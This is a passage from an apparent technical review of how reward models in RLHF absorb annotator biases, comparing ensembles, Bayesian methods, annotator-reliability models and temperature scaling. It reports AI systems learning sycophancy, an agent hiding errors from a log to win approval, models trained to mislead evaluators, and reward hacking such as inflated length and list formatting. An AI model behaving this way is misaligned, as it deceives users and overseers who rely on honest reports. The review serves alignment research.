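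Annotators also differ in how they use a rating scale and in what they value. *PEBS* (2026) notes that pooling their judgements fits the model to an average rater who matches none of them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led its reward models to learn spurious cues, such as text format.

Biases that most annotators share are more harmful, because pooling does not dilute them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that annotators favour longer answers and answers that match the user's beliefs, and that reward models pick up both tendencies. Training the language model then magnifies them. Developers usually maximise the score minus κ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the model they started with, π₀. The best policy under this objective is

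π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / κ)

Suppose flattering and plain answers are equally good and start out equally common, and annotators pick the flattering one 60% of the time. The reward model will score flattery 0.41 higher. With κ = 0.1, the trained language model will flatter 98% of the time.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed this mechanism in general. To a first approximation, the language model drifts towards agreeing with users if its agreeing answers have a higher average reward than its other answers. In their computational experiments, such reward gaps were common and caused drift in every configuration.

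Annotators may also be unable to see what they are judging. In an example from *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), an agent works in a user's terminal while the evaluator sees only a log file. The agent can earn approval by hiding errors from the log, or waste effort on verbose logging so that the evaluator doesn't underrate it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), training on a learned reward led evaluators to approve many more wrong answers than training on the correct answers did.

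### Ensembles of reward models

The remedy researchers have tried most is an ensemble, a set of reward models whose scores a developer combines by some rule. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. A larger reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human annotators, supplying both the preference labels and the scores treated as the true reward. In one version, they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among people.

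They compared three rules for combining scores. The penalised mean subtracts λ times the variance of the scores, and λ = 0.5 worked best in one of their main tests. Here are the three rules applied to two invented answers:

| Rule | Members' scores 2, 2, 2, 2, −3 | Members' scores 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 2 |
| Penalised mean, λ = 0.5 | −1 | 2 |
| Minimum | −3 | 2 |

The first test was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes up to 12,500 answers and the system returns the one with the highest combined score. With a single reward model, the true reward eventually fell as the score kept rising, which is called overoptimisation. This did not happen with the minimum or the penalised mean, but the plain mean still overoptimised when labels were flipped. All three rules improved the final true reward, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones.

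In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably hurt performance.

These results are encouraging for handling random error, which a fixed error rate in the likelihood also addresses. They provide little evidence about a wrong human model, because no annotator in the experiment was biased. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and reached a more negative conclusion. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. They built two kinds of ensemble, one from five models with different pretraining and one from five that differed only in fine-tuning.

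A larger reward model trained on the same data compared best-of-n summaries of Reddit posts with the starting model's summaries. Those chosen by the ensemble whose members differed in pretraining won 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single reward model. Ensembles also did better when the judge was a separate language model that had not seen those data, but the results showed more overoptimisation.

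The researchers then looked for exploits that every member rewarded:

- Answers in list format rose from roughly 8% of the preference data to about 50% of the assistant's output.
- Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

Both studies also tested the minimum, and they disagree about it. Eisenstein and colleagues found it inferior to the other rules overall, with small differences among the rest. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, offer an explanation in which all three rules come from a single formula:

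effective reward = −κ ln E[ exp(−r / κ) ]

E averages over the possible rewards of one answer. The formula approaches the mean as κ grows and the minimum as κ approaches zero. If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it equals μ − σ²/(2κ), which is the mean minus a penalty for variance. With κ = 1, it gives −1.42 for the first invented answer. For the second, it gives 2 at every κ. Taking the minimum ignores every score except the lowest, so it can do badly when the ensemble is small or its members are correlated. The paper contains no experiments.

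Newer experiments have mostly confirmed the limits that Eisenstein and colleagues found. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model to solve school mathematics problems, using the judgements of several evaluator models as its reward. Training was smoother than with one evaluator, but it still collapsed, with reward rising while accuracy fell. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) used five judges to pick the best of 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Picking the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although about 37% had one among the candidates. Using the minimum score instead gave 10.8%, and using the best single judge gave 7.5%. No rule differed clearly from the mean, although five judges beat the average single judge by 2.8 percentage points. The test used one small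 language model that rarely solved the problems.

Correcting exploits after they appear has not solved the problem either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) retrained a reward model on exploits from an earlier run, pairing good answers with answers that had triggered a penalty. The retrained reward model was about as accurate as the old one on average, and the language model exploited it too, mostly in different ways.

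### Why agreement is weak evidence

Suppose a developer trains five reward models on the choices of the person in the running example, who prefers B but picks A 60% of the time. With β = 1, all five will score A about 0.41 higher than B. Training on more of this person's choices will bring the models' scores closer together. The variance penalty will be near zero, and the minimum of the five scores will be almost the same as their mean.

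Ensemble members disagree where the data don't determine the reward. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, reward models had nearly the same accuracy on data like their training data, but two with different pretraining chose different answers from the same 16 candidates more than half the time. A wrong model of the annotators causes a different problem, because the data then determine the reward but give it the wrong value. Members that share a likelihood and a dataset would agree about option A whether the annotators preferred it or were biased towards it, so their agreement is hardly evidence for one explanation over the other. Stacking, which weights members by how well they predict held-out choices, would favour those that had learned the bias best.

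Afrin and Shihab proved a general version of this. They write each judge's score as the answer's true quality plus an error. If the true quality of flattering answers were lower by some amount and every judge's error on them were higher by the same amount, all the scores and the disagreements between judges would stay the same. So no statistic computed from the scores can reveal an error that all judges share, and a developer needs an outside measure of quality to detect it.

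They also calculated how little extra judges add. If J judges have errors of equal variance and average correlation ρ, their mean is as precise as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In their data, four judges were worth about 1.5. Under this formula that implies a correlation of about 0.56, and no number of further judges with the same correlation would be worth more than 1.8 independent ones. The true figure may be better, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and noise in that judge looks exactly like an error shared by the whole panel.

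Outside evidence is hard to collect in useful amounts. Afrin and Shihab bound the damage from shared errors using two independent measures of quality. With 80 problems, the bound was too loose to be informative, and they estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs of answers.

### Approximate Bayesian reward models

A Bayesian reward model is meant to give a posterior over rewards without training several networks. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) starts from an ordinary reward model, approximates the posterior over a small set of added weights, and subtracts a penalty from the reward where the resulting uncertainty is high. It still uses the Bradley-Terry model as its likelihood.

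*RewardUQ* (2026) compared four methods under the same conditions: ensembles of small output networks, ensembles of fine-tuned adapters, random dropout, and a Bayesian linear output layer. The experiments used three training datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and started from language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The Bayesian layer performed best in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks did better on one dataset. The size and prior training of the starting model mattered most. Prior work had usually started from generic models, but models already tuned to predict preferences would have worked better. The study did not test whether any of the methods prevents overoptimisation in reinforcement learning.

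The Bayesian layer shows why this kind of uncertainty misses bias. Let z be the network's internal representation of an answer. The uncertainty of the answer's score is

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), with H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

The sum runs over the comparisons, and λ sets the strength of the prior. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in any pair leaves H unchanged, so the uncertainty depends on which answers people compared and not on which they chose. If every annotator reversed every choice, u would be the same. (The exact formula also weights each comparison by how close the fitted scores are, which lets the choices in indirectly. *RewardUQ* leaves the weights out to save computation.)

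### Reliability for each annotator

Researchers can also keep the Bradley-Terry model and give each annotator k a separate rationality coefficient:

P(k picks y over y′) = σ( β_k (r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) )

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), the coefficient runs from 0 for someone who labels at random to 1 for the idealised annotator. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) instead estimates a table of error rates for each annotator, together with the preferences themselves. The table can show, for example, that an annotator declares too many ties. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that using a single number per person assumes each person is equally reliable in every context, but an annotator may judge poetry well and code badly.

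*RE-PO* is one of the few methods with results from real annotators. The researchers used it to train two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on a dataset that records who made each choice. The method rated most annotators as reliable and gave less weight to the choices of a sizeable minority. Both models did better than ones trained by ordinary direct preference optimisation, and the advantage held when the researchers changed the automatic judge. These judges are also language models, so they may share the annotators' tastes.

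Such methods learn who is reliable mainly from who agrees with whom. Suppose seven annotators pick the flattering answer 80% of the time and three pick it 20% of the time. The data fit equally well if flattery is better and the seven are right 80% of the time, or if flattery is worse and the three are right 80% of the time. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes this ambiguity in models that allow negative reliability, where reversing the sign of every reward and every annotator's reliability leaves the predictions unchanged. Assuming that most annotators do better than chance selects the first explanation, in which flattery is better. A model that allows negative reliability would then treat the three as reporting the opposite of the truth and count their choices as further evidence for flattery.

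Questions with a known answer could break the tie, as the prize test does in the running example. Each question would have to pair a flattering answer with a better plain one, because all ten annotators are attentive and would pass a question that only catches careless clicking.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects a trained reward model that is overconfident or underconfident. It divides the difference between two scores by a number T, so that the predicted probability that y is preferred to y′ becomes σ((r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) / T), and picks the T that best predicts a separate set of choices. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) fitted T on 11,026 pairs for each reward model and measured the quality of the model's probabilities on 11,535 others.

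*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that the method changes how sharp the probabilities are but not how the answers are ranked. Best-of-n sampling therefore returns the same answer as before when a single T is used. In reinforcement learning, dividing the scores by T has the same effect as multiplying the KL penalty κ by T. With T = 2, the language model that flattered 98% of the time would flatter 88% of the time.

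If the held-out labels come from the same kind of annotators, the method also calibrates the model to their biased choices rather than to what they want. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls the calibration of reward models an open problem, partly because the same score can mean different things for a coding question and a creative one. The scores also drift as the language model improves, so a fit from an early stage of training may stop being valid.

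### Remedies without a test at this scale

Tempering the likelihood appears to be untested in reward models for language models. *RewardUQ*'s list of methods includes ensembles, approximate Bayesian inference, models that predict their own variance and measures based on score margins, but no tempered likelihood. Without a prior or other penalty, tempering would not change an ordinary reward model, because multiplying the whole loss by η = 0.2 does not move its minimum. In a Bayesian output layer, tempering with the same η would multiply the sum in H by 0.2 and raise the uncertainty by a factor of up to 2.2. *RewardUQ* already multiplies the uncertainty by an adjustable factor, which has nearly the same effect when data are plentiful.

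General statistical results suggest that tempering would bring modest gains in reward models. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) describes tempering as helpful against misspecification in small to moderate samples, and reward models learn from far more choices than that.

The same catalogue lists no method that uses a residual hypothesis. It covers only methods for measuring uncertainty, so such a hypothesis may have been tested elsewhere. Random choice, the simplest likelihood for a residual hypothesis, would poorly describe annotators who consistently favour longer responses.

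Developers have tried building a known bias into the model, but mostly by correcting the data or the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops flattery from increasing. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that two corrections for length weakened the link between length and reward, but lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer. The annotator-specific methods fit one reliability to each person and don't weigh whether that person is swayed by flattery or honest but erratic, so they don't test averaging over biased human models.

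Developers who learn rewards from comparisons usually have no written reward to take literally as a fallback. The closest substitute is the KL penalty, which keeps the language model near its starting behaviour. Coste and colleagues tested the penalty alone and found that it worked only at a strength that gave up much of the improvement.
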